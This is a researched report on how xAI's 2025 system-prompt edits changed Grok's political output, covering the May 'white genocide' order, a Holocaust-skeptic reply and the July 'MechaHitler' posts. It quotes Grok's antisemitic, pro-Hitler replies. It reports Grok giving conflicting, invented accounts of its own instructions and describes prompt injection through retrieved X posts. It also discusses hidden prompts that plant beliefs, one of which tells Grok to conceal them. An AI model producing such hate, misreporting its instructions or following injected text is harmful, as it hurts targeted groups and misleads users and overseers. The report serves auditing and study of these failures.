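# xAI's 2025 changes to Grok's system prompt and their effects on its political output

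## How Grok produces a reply and where the system prompt fits

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company, which launched it in November 2023. Musk also owns the social network X, where since March 2025 any user can call Grok into a public conversation by tagging its account. He sees it as an alternative to chatbots that he considers left-leaning, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

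A system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message, and the operator can change it without retraining the model. Several times in 2025, Grok's answers about politics, race and Elon Musk changed abruptly after someone at xAI edited its system prompt. Some of the edits were deliberate, but xAI called one unauthorized and blamed another on old instructions restored by mistake. The company began publishing its prompts in May 2025. Few companies have left so public a record of what they told a model and what the model then wrote, so Grok is a good case for studying how far a provider can change a deployed model's values through prompts alone.

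This report calls the company xAI, its name throughout 2025. Sources from 2026 use that name and two later ones. In July 2026, five months after xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, Moon (2026) reported the change to SpaceXAI in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. On 4 October 2026, Musk said the company would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

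### From the weights to the reply

When someone asks Grok a question, software combines several pieces of text into one input. The model then extends that input one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until the answer is complete. So the answer depends on the model and on everything in the input.

The model itself consists of its weights, billions of numbers set during training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes how developers arrive at them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across very large collections of text. At that stage it can continue a text but has not yet been trained to answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it is likely to continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

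Post-training, which follows this first pass over text, teaches the model to follow instructions. Developers show the model prompts paired with good answers, and published work suggests that 13,000 pairs, or even 1,000, can be enough for it to follow instructions that weren't in its training. Then people rank several of its answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model to predict the rankings. They adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. All of this changes the same weights, so post-training doesn't create a separate part that an operator could later swap out.

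Post-training introduces political judgments before anyone writes a system prompt. Developers write rules for the people who rank answers, covering which questions have a right answer, whose views deserve consideration and how to respond to a user who is wrong. These annotators also apply their own judgment. A system prompt is text at the top of the model's input, and the model follows it because post-training rewarded following instructions. That training also shapes how readily the model obeys and how firmly it refuses.

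The system prompt comes first in the input. xAI's version is a template that software fills in for each conversation. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese-language copy of the files as xAI first published them, shows that the May 2025 chat prompt first identified the model as Grok 3, built by xAI, and then listed its tools. The template left out the line about searching the web and X if search was off, and added a passage about earlier conversations if memory was on. The model could therefore have somewhat different instructions for two people using the same product on the same day.

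Next comes retrieval, in which the software searches the web or X during a reply and adds what it finds to the text the model reads. In February 2025 the independent AI researcher Simon Willison noted that Grok 3 apparently searched for relevant posts as part of every response. In *14 posts tagged “grok”*, Willison describes a demonstration by Fabian Stelzer that retrieved posts can change a reply. Someone had posted an instruction on X alongside an invented word, and when a user then put that word into a question, Grok replied with a haiku praising an AI product called Glif. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can happen because retrieved posts enter the same stream of text as the operator's instructions, and the model has only its training to tell them apart. Newer models can also begin to answer, decide to search, and then continue using the results, so retrieval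 doesn't always come before the answer.

When a user tags Grok in public, the input also includes the earlier posts in the thread. Other people wrote much of that text, and some of them never addressed the bot. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025. Most were short, with three turns the most common length, but some ran to about 4,000 turns. Grok's instructions partly determine how closely it follows a thread's tone, and this became important in July 2025.

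The user's message comes last, and details in it other than the question can also affect the reply. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six deployed systems, Timoneda had the user reveal a randomly assigned political identity in small talk before asking about a political topic. On abortion, Grok moved toward conservative users and gave liberal users centrist answers, although the weights and, presumably, xAI's instructions were the same for both groups.

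Software outside the model may also affect a reply. Timoneda mentions classifiers that block a request before it reaches the model and filters that alter an answer before it reaches the user. Neither is part of the system prompt, but from the outside their effects can look much like those of the prompt.

### What takes minutes and what takes retraining

A system prompt is a text file that the operator's software sends to the model with every request, because the model keeps no memory of it. An edit therefore takes effect as soon as the new version is in service. Search settings, filters and the conditions in the template are about as quick to change. An edit can also go live with little internal review. In February 2025, according to the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin, one employee changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, and xAI reverted the change after users pointed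 it out.

Changing the weights requires more training and then the release of a new version of the model. Grok 3 came out on 17 February 2025 and Grok 4 on 9 July, and the first three prompt events of the year all fell between those dates. Grok 3's weights may have stayed roughly constant over that period, in which case the prompt would explain most of the changes in behavior, but a developer can update a model's weights without changing its version number. Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", which could describe a new prompt, further training or both. Two weeks earlier he had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on, so xAI was at least planning further training while it was also changing the prompt.

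Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested whether editing the system prompt alone changes Grok's answers. They took the prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4 and wrote a variant that leaned toward a conservative Christian worldview. They asked the model general questions about politics, society and religion under each version, converted the answers into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and averaged each version's set. Then they compared the similarity of the two averages with the similarity they got after shuffling answers at random between the sets. If the real sets are less alike than nearly all the shuffled ones, the prompts probably differ. The test flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompts differed and none of the 13 in which they were the same.

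This is good evidence that adding a few lines to the prompt changes the output without retraining. It doesn't show much about the size or direction of the change, because the test detects any difference, however small, and one hand-written variant is a small sample of what a company might try. Earlier work with the same method found that even typing errors in a prompt can produce a positive result.

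*Trained values* are the tendencies that come from a model's weights and show when no instruction pushes it either way. They have to be inferred from many answers, under several prompts or none, because any single answer also depends on that day's instructions, the search results, the thread, the person asking and some chance in how the model picks its words.

A *stance* is the position that a person or another model assigns to an answer on a political question. It describes the output, and showing that it also reflects the model's weights takes further work. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservative ones. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether training, a prompt or a filter produced such a difference in a commercial product, because developers disclose only part of what they do.

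### The reply bot, the assistant and the API

People meet Grok in three main forms, and each has its own system prompt.

The *@grok reply bot* is the account on X that answers in public when a user tags it, often in a post of under 450 characters. The *Grok assistant* is the private chat product on the web, in the apps and inside X. The *published prompts* are copies of the prompts for both that xAI uploads to a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. In July 2025, Willison found that the lines xAI blamed for the reply bot's antisemitic posts were not in the repository's history. Smaller features have their own prompts. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a news report from May 2025, lists one for the reply bot and another for the button that explains a post.

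Developers use the *API* to send queries to the model from their own software, and they write the system prompt themselves. xAI's *Chat Completions*, a page of its developer documentation updated in October 2026, tells developers to use the system message to define how the model should respond. Its sample message is a single sentence telling the model that it is Grok, a helpful and useful AI built by SpaceXSI. Each request is independent, so a developer who wants the model to take account of an earlier exchange must send it again. Real Python, a site for programmers, explains that Grok can search the web or X through the API only if the developer includes those tools in the request.

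The sample request on xAI's page is two short sentences, perhaps 25 or 30 tokens, yet the sample response lists 716 input tokens. The figures may come from another request, or the service may add several hundred tokens of its own before the developer's text. If the service does add tokens, even an API query with no system prompt would not show how the model behaves without instructions.

All three products can run on the same weights, so retraining reaches every product that adopts the new version. A prompt edit reaches only the products that use that prompt, so xAI can change the reply bot's instructions without affecting the assistant or software that calls the API. When xAI adjusted Grok 4 in mid-July 2025, it made separate changes to separate files (Willison, 2025).

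The same separation limits what an experiment can show. A researcher who queries Grok through the API learns how the model behaves under the researcher's own prompt. That helps in studying its trained values but is a poor guide to what the reply bot was posting that week. Screenshots of the reply bot show what it posted, but they don't separate the effects of the different layers.

### What people ask the reply bot

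The edits of May and July 2025 concerned the reply bot, and how much they mattered depends partly on what people use it for. The best figures come from Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026). *Asking Grok* randomly sampled Grok's replies on X from 7 March 2025, when the reply bot arrived, to 28 May, and kept the 169,137 for which both the question and the answer could be recovered. Google's language model Gemma 3 then labeled each pair by purpose and topic, with one purpose per question but possibly several topics per pair.

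Politics was the most common topic, at 38.0 percent of pairs, followed by entertainment (35.5), science (21.8), the economy (21.6) and society (15.6), with crime, war and health behind. In 36.6 percent of questions, users wanted information. In 17.8 percent, they wanted the bot to verify something, typically by tagging it and adding a few words such as "is this true?". Another 12.5 percent were attempts to debate or to have the bot settle an argument. Almost 80 percent of questions were replies in an existing thread, so users are usually reacting to someone else's claim.

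The political share is approximate. Two research assistants who labeled 500 of the pairs by hand agreed with each other only moderately on topic (a Cohen's kappa of 0.558, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also leaves out exchanges in which the user had since deleted the question or restricted the account. If people delete political posts more often than other posts, the true political share is higher.

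Migliarini and colleagues make a stronger claim from their larger collection of 1,098,394 posts. They argue that users bring Grok in mainly to arbitrate polarizing debates, citing the ten most frequent topics, which include Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, relations between Turks and Kurds, and vaccine safety. But their software identified 1,112 topics, and entertainment may split into hundreds of small clusters, one for each film or football club, while a war forms a single large one. The labeled random sample is a better guide to the share of use that is political, and it suggests something under half.

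Most Grok replies reach few people. In the sample of Bobek and colleagues, the median reply had 44 views and no likes, and 76.8 percent of users tagged the bot only once. Grok answered within a median of 2.68 minutes, while Community Notes, X's crowd-written corrections, took a median of 21 hours to appear on posts that received one. A change to the reply bot's instructions therefore reaches people mostly one at a time, often on a disputed claim and before any human correction appears. The few replies that became news in 2025 reached far more people through screenshots and press reports.

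### The prompt events of 2025

Czopek gives the dates and kinds of instruction for the February, May and early July events, except for the July lines on tone and engagement, which come from an xAI statement that Willison quotes. Willison also documents the mid-July changes. The February row names the assistant because the reply bot did not yet exist.

| Date (2025) | Product | Kind of instruction |
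|---|---|---|
| By 23 February | Grok assistant (Grok 3) | Ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation |
| 14–15 May | @grok reply bot | Give a specific response on one political topic |
| 6–8 July | @grok reply bot | Treat media viewpoints as biased; do not avoid "politically incorrect" claims; match the tone of the post and keep the reply engaging |
| By 15 July | Grok 4 (two prompt files) | Do not draw answers from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok; do not trust outside sources about Grok's own identity |

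## The May 2025 edit that ordered an answer about South Africa

On 14 May 2025, people who tagged Grok on X to ask about baseball, television or a photograph of a dog got answers that turned abruptly to the killing of white farmers in South Africa and "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about a plot to exterminate white people. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) cites police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the usual motive. The claim of white genocide was in the news at the time. Donald Trump's administration had just admitted a first group of white South Africans as refugees, and Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often repeated the claim.

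xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it posted a statement on X, which VentureBeat printed in full. The company wrote of "an unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May. The change had ordered "a specific response on a political topic", in breach of xAI's own rules and values, and whoever made it had got round the company's process for reviewing changes to the prompts. xAI promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

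xAI gave the time of the edit but not the time of its reversal. In most accounts the replies lasted a few hours on Wednesday, and in one they continued all afternoon. If that means afternoon on the US East Coast, the instruction was in effect for at least six hours. By Thursday Grok had stopped, and many of the replies had been deleted. The press accounts therefore rely on screenshots and a few reporters' own tests, and none includes a count of the off-topic replies.

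### Why the order reached questions about baseball

The reply bot has one system prompt, which precedes every question. An operator who wants a particular answer on one topic therefore has to include that instruction for all topics and rely on the model to apply it only when relevant. This often works. For example, the model will ignore a passage about handling images when there is no image. It works less well when the instruction has no condition attached. Read literally, an instruction to accept some claim as true applies to every conversation, and the most obvious way to follow it is to state the claim.

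On Wednesday, before the fix, Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo she had taken at the Westminster dog show and asking, "is this true?" Grok's answer began with "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial" (Newsday, 2025). A photo of a dog makes no claim, so if the system prompt contained one about South Africa, that may have been the only claim in the input that "this" could refer to. Requests to check whether something is true are a large part of the reply bot's work, so many users were asking the kind of question most likely to trigger the ordered answer.

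Grok's reply to a baseball podcast's account shows how the layers of the input combine. The account had asked about the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, the Baltimore Orioles' shortstop. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* reproduces the full answer. Grok first put Henderson's WAR for the season, an estimate of the wins a player has added to his team, at about 6.5. It then continued, "Regarding the South African context", and said that the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer" was highly controversial, although courts protected it as speech. It said that AfriForum, a group that campaigns for Afrikaners, considered farm murders racially driven, but that they were due to broader crime according to official data. It also said there was "no conclusive evidence of genocide per mainstream analyses".

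The user's message explains only the first sentence. The facts in both halves came from the weights or from a search, and an outsider can't tell which. The baseball figure is probably wrong either way, because WAR accumulates over a season and this one was about seven weeks old. The thread and the search results probably don't explain the second half, since Grok brought up the same subject under a message from the Pope, a question about a wrestling match and Golbeck's dog. Those replies had different users, threads and searches, and shared only the system prompt and the weights. xAI had announced no new model that day, which makes the prompt the more likely cause. Grok's wording also suggests this, because "Regarding the South African context" is how one returns to a subject that somebody has already raised, and this one had probably appeared in the instructions.

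Two researchers suspected the prompt before xAI confirmed it. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that a subtler change made through the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt but allowed for two other causes. Further training might have gone wrong and left the model applying a newly learned pattern everywhere, or xAI might have used a method that Anthropic demonstrated in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that Anthropic amplified the parts of its model that represent the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot then brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything. This weakens Guzdial's first reason, because it shows that a change inside the model can also bring one subject into unrelated answers.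 His second reason is stronger, because Grok's behavior changed and changed back within about a day.

According to Talking Points Memo's *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, independent researchers got similar replies by placing text of this kind ahead of ordinary prompts. Their text told the model always to treat the claims of white genocide as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer". The replies show that an instruction can produce the effect without mentioning unrelated questions, but not that xAI's prompt used the same words. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* quotes one version of the order, given by Grok itself, that required the model to include the perspective "even if the query is unrelated". If that version was accurate, Grok raised the subject in unrelated answers because it was instructed to.

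### Grok's accounts of its own instructions

Some of Wednesday's replies mentioned the order without anyone asking about it. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) describes a thread about a congressional hearing in which a user asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. Grok wrote an equivocal paragraph about Kennedy, then added that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real" and to treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. Landymore quotes another reply, in which Grok wrote that the instruction "conflicts with my design" to give evidence-based answers. It cited South African courts, including a 2025 ruling that had called the claims "imagined". Grok gave its longest explanation to Nolan and Smith, telling them that the order from "my creators at xAI" had overridden its usual attention to relevance and verified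 information, and it apologized.

Grok also gave explanations that contradict these. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) reports that Grok told the site on Thursday that a fine-tuning update had given too much weight to the topic's "embeddings", its numerical representation inside the model. In this account, its instruction had been to balance statistics on farm attacks with debunking the genocide claims, which is close to the opposite of accepting them. A reader of The Present Age (2025) copied out an answer in which Grok said it was "not accurate" that xAI had instructed it at all and blamed an over-weighted subset of its training data. After xAI's statement, Grok told a user that "some rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts, though xAI had not used the word "rogue" or said outright that the person was an employee.

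These accounts differ in value mainly because of when Grok gave them. While an instruction is in service, it is part of the text the model reads, so the model can copy it out. After a reversal, the model can no longer check what its prompt contained the day before. It also has no record of its own training, so the story about embeddings can't have come from inspecting one. It can only write a plausible explanation from the user's question and whatever a search returns. CNBC Africa reported that Grok's earlier answers about the incident had drawn on X posts and press coverage. By Thursday morning the chatbot was denying that anyone had programmed it to discuss the subject.

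The unprompted remark in the thread about Kennedy is therefore better evidence than the long apology to Nolan and Smith, because the apology described the problem as already fixed. Even Wednesday's replies weren't fully independent of one another, since once one was public, a search could return it and the next answer could repeat it.

A model's description of its prompt can also be accurate. In February, Grok described an instruction to ignore certain sources, and an xAI engineer then acknowledged the change. In May, the company confirmed only that an order on "a political topic" had existed, and it never released the text. The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it presented as the altered prompt. The screenshot circulated widely, but Platformer warned against trusting it because all chatbots make things up.

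Comparing a chatbot's answers over time is a sounder way to detect such an order than questioning the chatbot. Kröger and Barkett tried this with system prompts that gave a model a belief in some conspiracy theory and told it to let the belief guide its answers without mentioning it, then asked only general political questions. Across three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, their statistical test flagged 185 of the 186 comparisons in which a prompt had planted a belief, and wrongly flagged two of the 114 in which the prompts matched. An auditor who had saved a set of Grok's answers on 13 May could have run the same test on new answers the next day. It would have shown that something had changed, but not the wording of the edit, and it assumes that the underlying model stayed the same.

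### Doubts about the Holocaust death toll

On Thursday 15 May, a user asked Grok, "How many Jews did Hitler kill?" According to Calcalist, Grok replied that historical records, "often cited by mainstream sources", put the figure at around six million. It added that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" because people can manipulate numbers to suit a political story. It then called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide. There is extensive primary evidence, including Nazi Germany's own records and population studies from before and after the war. Grok did not offer a lower number, but The Independent (2025) noted that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes gross minimization of the number of victims.

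Grok again gave conflicting explanations. In a Friday reply quoted in Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025), it attributed its Holocaust answer to the 14 May edit, which it said had made it question mainstream narratives. Another reply described a "programming error, not intentional denial". Futurism (2025) quotes a third, which called the Holocaust answer "nuanced, not skeptical", although Grok had used the word "skeptical" in that answer.

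Sources disagree on whether xAI linked Grok's Holocaust reply to the unauthorized prompt change. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that the company attributed the reply to the change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), updated several times that week, reported that xAI had not clarified whether the two were related. The other coverage quotes only Grok, and xAI's own statement does not mention the Holocaust. The most likely explanation is that a writer mistook the chatbot's words for the company's.

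The Decoder suggested that the reply might have been a side effect of the edit, which had reportedly told Grok to be skeptical of mainstream narratives in general. Grok may have applied this to the Holocaust. But the report of that instruction came from Grok. The edit may also have been gone by the time someone asked about the Holocaust, since CNBC was getting normal answers about South Africa by Thursday morning, though the hour of that question isn't clear from the coverage.

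The Holocaust reply has a better-documented possible cause. Newsday found that the prompts xAI put on GitHub that Thursday included the lines "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The Holocaust reply likewise expressed skepticism and slighted the mainstream. So did a reply from Wednesday about HBO's name changes, in which Grok added that it was "skeptical of both narratives" on South Africa because sources can be biased. If those lines were part of the reply bot's ordinary instructions, the approved prompt may have produced the Holocaust answer without any unauthorized edit. That would be worse for xAI than a side effect of the edit. However, a single reply isn't enough to establish the cause, and by 21 May The Decoder found Grok answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

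### Who made the edit

xAI's statement didn't say who made the edit. It mentioned employees only in promising that they would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, but many readers took it to mean that one employee had acted alone. Two versions of an Associated Press story differ on this point. The one that Newsday carried said "an employee at xAI" made the change, while the one on Cheddar said it was "someone — the company didn't say who". heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI also didn't explain how that person got access or why nobody noticed at first. Nor did the company say what happened to the people responsible.

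An employee could plausibly have acted alone, since xAI had already blamed one for the February edit and the result was so clumsy that it is hard to imagine anyone tested it first. VentureBeat also raised the possibility of a failed experiment or a disgruntled worker making a statement.

The evidence that Musk was involved in the edit is circumstantial, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* sets it out. On 13 May, Musk shared a post claiming that each of the hundreds of white crosses along a South African road stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race. The edit came at 3:15 the next morning. People joked that only Musk would be awake then, and Gizmodo added that it was early afternoon in Qatar, where he was about to land.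 Gizmodo acknowledged that there was no proof of his involvement and suggested that workers might have seen Grok correct their boss and acted on his behalf.

The timing is only weak evidence, because Grok often contradicted Musk, on immigration and transgender issues among others, and almost any edit would have followed some recent contradiction. The content of the order is better evidence. It matched a claim that Musk was promoting that week, which makes an accident unlikely and suggests that the editor shared his view, wanted to please him or wanted to embarrass him. If the edit was "unauthorized", as xAI said, that seems to rule out an instruction from Musk, but a subordinate could still have acted on a remark of his and skipped review. xAI presumably has a log showing which account changed the file, but after what it called "a thorough investigation" it published neither the log nor a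 name.

### How far Grok followed the order

Grok followed the instruction badly, whoever wrote it. It raised the genocide claim in unrelated conversations but mostly declined to endorse it. The Henderson reply ended without evidence of genocide, the reply about the Pope noted that courts dismissed the idea as a myth, and in other threads Grok quoted the order alongside the rulings against the claim. If the edit had changed what the model treated as true, one would expect Grok to assert the claim when the subject came up and otherwise leave it alone. Golbeck also noticed that the answers made nearly identical points each time, whereas a chatbot's wording and emphasis normally vary. Grok seems to have been reciting an order, and it stopped when the order was removed.

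The order had some effect on the stance of the answers. On Wednesday, Grok called the claim "debated" or "highly controversial", and in its reply about the Pope it said "the truth is murky". On Thursday, it told Nolan and Smith that "no credible evidence" supported the claim and that white nationalist groups promoted it. Someone who read only Wednesday's answers could have thought the question was open. The comparison is rough because the reporters asked about the claim directly on Thursday, while Grok brought it up unprompted on Wednesday. Users also chose which replies to screenshot, and the strangest ones spread furthest. Some answers went further than the well-known examples, and The Decoder mentions replies that relied on sources anti-racism researchers consider unreliable.

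Grok's trained values probably contributed to its resistance, since it cited the court rulings despite an explicit instruction to accept the claim. But the line about being "extremely skeptical" may have been in the same prompt, and instructions both to accept a claim and to doubt everything could produce much the same wavering. Separating the two effects would take an experiment with the real prompt, which only xAI has.

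## The July 2025 instructions on tone and the antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok's reply bot praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and singled people out for having Jewish surnames, and xAI switched it off. In a post-mortem published on the night of 11 July, the company said it had run experiments on the bot's prompt and traced the posts to three sentences in old instructions, which a code update had brought back by mistake.

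Early coverage blamed different sentences in the reply bot's instructions, because xAI had changed those instructions twice in a day and a half. People still confuse the two changes. For example, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025), a report on the post-mortem, describes the outdated instructions using one line from each change.

### Two changes in a day and a half

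xAI made the deliberate change on Sunday 6 July. At 7:01 PM Eastern time, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, the company added lines to the prompts it publishes on GitHub. On questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, Grok was to look for sources representing all parties and "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It was not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them well. It was also never to mention these instructions unless someone asked directly.

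The accidental change came at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July. According to xAI, engineers updated code "upstream" of the reply bot, which seems to mean software that helps assemble the input before the model reads it. The update caused that software to append instructions the company had stopped using. xAI didn't say when it had last used them. The instructions remained active for about 16 hours.

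The table shows the times of both changes in a single time zone. xAI gave its times in Pacific time, and the others come from Czopek's report on the published lines and Peters's *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*.

| US Eastern time, July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| Saturday 5 | Asked who puts subversive themes into Hollywood films, Grok names "Jewish executives" |
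| Sunday 6, 7:01 PM | xAI adds the lines on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims to its published prompts |
| Tuesday 8, about 2 AM | The code update restores the old instructions |
| Tuesday 8, about 6 PM | Grok calls its posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" |
| Tuesday 8, 6:13 PM | xAI disables the reply bot |
| Tuesday 8, by 9:50 PM | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompts |
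| Wednesday 9 | Musk writes that Grok was "too compliant"; xAI releases Grok 4 |

### What Grok posted on 8 July

The best-documented thread began with a mistaken identification. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok claimed to recognize a woman in a screenshot from a video, tagged an X account with the surname Steinberg, and accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. NPR found what looked like the same video in a TikTok post from 2021, and the X account seemed to have no connection to the woman. Czopek, citing Rolling Stone, calls the X account a troll account that had described the dead children as "future fascists".

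Grok then remarked on the surname, adding "Every damn time, as they say". The phrase comes from an antisemitic meme that people post when someone in the news has a Jewish name. When several users asked what it meant, Grok wrote in a reply quoted by CBS News that people with such surnames "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". It offered only the meme as support.

Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network that is a hub for extremists, drew attention to the replies by commenting "Incredible things are happening". Under his post, a user asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to "deal with this ...", and Grok named Hitler. Another user asked why Hitler would be effective. Grok's answer, which Czopek takes from the New York Times, described rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and sending them to camps, and praised the method for leaving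 nothing half done.

Peters quotes another reply in which Grok credited Hitler with solutions to immigration, to Hollywood's "degeneracy" and to an economy bled by "rootless cosmopolitans", an old code phrase for Jews. Grok also "proudly" took the name "MechaHitler", a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and later called it satire. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded the bot into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives. *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, by Field, reports that it made graphic sexual threats against a user. Grok also went on tirades in other languages. Turkey blocked some access to the bot, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

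xAI said its staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. But the bot kept running until 3:13 PM Pacific, at least three hours later. Text replies stopped first, and Grok answered only with images for a while before those stopped too. The private assistant kept working, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT.

At about 7 PM Eastern, the Grok account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This sounds like an output filter, but Peters notes that the company didn't explain it. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt that evening, but Field found it back a week later. The revised wording quoted by The Decoder required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" for politically incorrect claims, and allowed Grok to ignore a user who tried to force a partisan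 answer to a subjective political question.

### Eleven restored instructions and three suspects

xAI's post-mortem lists the restored text in full. There are eleven instructions, six on content and character and five on formatting. Several look harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and not promising to take actions on a user's behalf. Others are more pointed. Grok was to be a "maximally based" AI, "based" being internet slang for unapologetic about unpopular opinions. If any news or world event was related to a post, Grok had to mention it. The list also includes the May prompt's lines on being "extremely skeptical" and not deferring to the media.

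To find the cause, xAI used ablation, which means removing instructions one at a time to see which produces a behavior. A tester collects threads that drew bad replies and runs them through the bot with the full prompt, several times each because the model's word choice is partly random. The tester then deletes one instruction, runs the same threads again and counts how many replies are bad. If the count drops sharply, that instruction contributed to the bad replies. The tester restores it before testing the next.

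xAI reported "multiple ablations and experiments" and named three "operative lines". The offense line told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The tone line read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The engagement line asked Grok to reply "just like a human", to keep the reply engaging and not to repeat information already in the post.

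The company then described the harm these lines did, without matching each harm to a line. It said Grok had ignored its "core values" and given unethical or controversial opinions in order to be engaging. The engagement line is the obvious source of this, since refusals are seldom engaging and an instruction to hold the user's interest discourages them. The tone line accounts for another harm the company described, in which Grok reinforced leanings that users had already brought into a thread, including hate speech, and put following the earlier posts ahead of declining an unsavory request.

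xAI gave no separate mechanism for the offense line. Its likely contribution is candor without a limit. The published line of 6 July allowed politically incorrect claims only if Grok could substantiate them, while the restored one had no such condition and named a group of people whom Grok need not mind offending.

These mechanisms are xAI's interpretation. An ablation can show that removing a line changes the output, but not why. It can also miss a line's effect if another line has the same effect. If "maximally based" and "not afraid to offend" each make the model willing to be hateful, deleting only one would change little, and the test would find little effect from either. Eleven instructions allow 2,048 combinations, and removing them one at a time tests only eleven. xAI may have tested more, but the "based" line could still have contributed even though xAI didn't list it among the responsible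 instructions.

The post-mortem also gives slightly inconsistent wording for the instructions. The full list has "You tell like it is", while the list of operative lines has "You tell it like it is". Further down, xAI quotes "follow the tone and context" as an instruction, although no restored line contains those words. These are probably copying errors, but they matter here because the exact text is under investigation.

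xAI wrote that before it releases changes to the reply bot, it tests the whole system, including the specialized prompt, "against the distribution of personas on X". Those tests should have caught a bot that mirrors extremists, since X has many of them. Either the tests missed the problem, or xAI released the update without them because it changed surrounding code and wasn't a new prompt or model. xAI didn't say which, but it promised additional monitoring and pre-release checks.

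### How a hostile thread feeds back into the reply

Grok receives the earlier posts in a thread in the same input as xAI's instructions. Ordinarily it only responds to those posts, but the tone instruction required it to match their tone as well. When a post was full of contempt for some group, xAI's instructions now called for a contemptuous reply rather than a calm one.

Mirroring a post's tone would, by itself, keep a thread about as hostile as it already was. Hostility grows only if each reply adds something, which the instruction to write lively replies that didn't repeat the post encouraged. A sharper version of the same insult would follow both instructions, whereas a sober correction would avoid repetition but break the tone.

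When a user tags Grok in a thread where it has already posted, its input includes its own last post, and language models tend to continue in the manner of the text before them. The exchanges about the Steinberg account show how quickly this can escalate. Grok made an insinuation about a surname, and users asked what it meant, which invited Grok to state the stereotype outright. The next questioner treated the stereotype as "this problem" and asked who could deal with it, and the one after that asked why Hitler would be effective. Each question took the previous answer for granted, so Grok could end up praising the Holocaust without anyone asking for that at the start.

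A user asked the question about Hitler under Torba's post, not in the original thread, so by then the exchange had spread through people as well as through the model's input. Torba's followers saw that the bot would say such things and asked it for more. xAI said it switched the bot off because of "increased abusive usage", which suggests that the volume was growing through the day. The posts could also have spread through Grok's search function, as happened days later when Grok 4 picked up the "MechaHitler" meme while searching for its own surname.

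This account fits xAI's mechanisms, but the screenshots show only the order of the posts, not the input behind each one. It also doesn't explain how the exchanges began. In those that NPR and CBS quote, Grok appears to have added the remark about the surname itself, before users started asking about it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. If so, Grok had no hostile user to copy at that point, and the link between a Jewish name and the meme must have come from posts it had retrieved or from its weights.

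### Whether the published lines were responsible

On 10 July, Willison's best guess was that the lines of 6 July had caused the antisemitic posts. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". On 12 July Willison added a correction, because xAI had blamed a different set of instructions.

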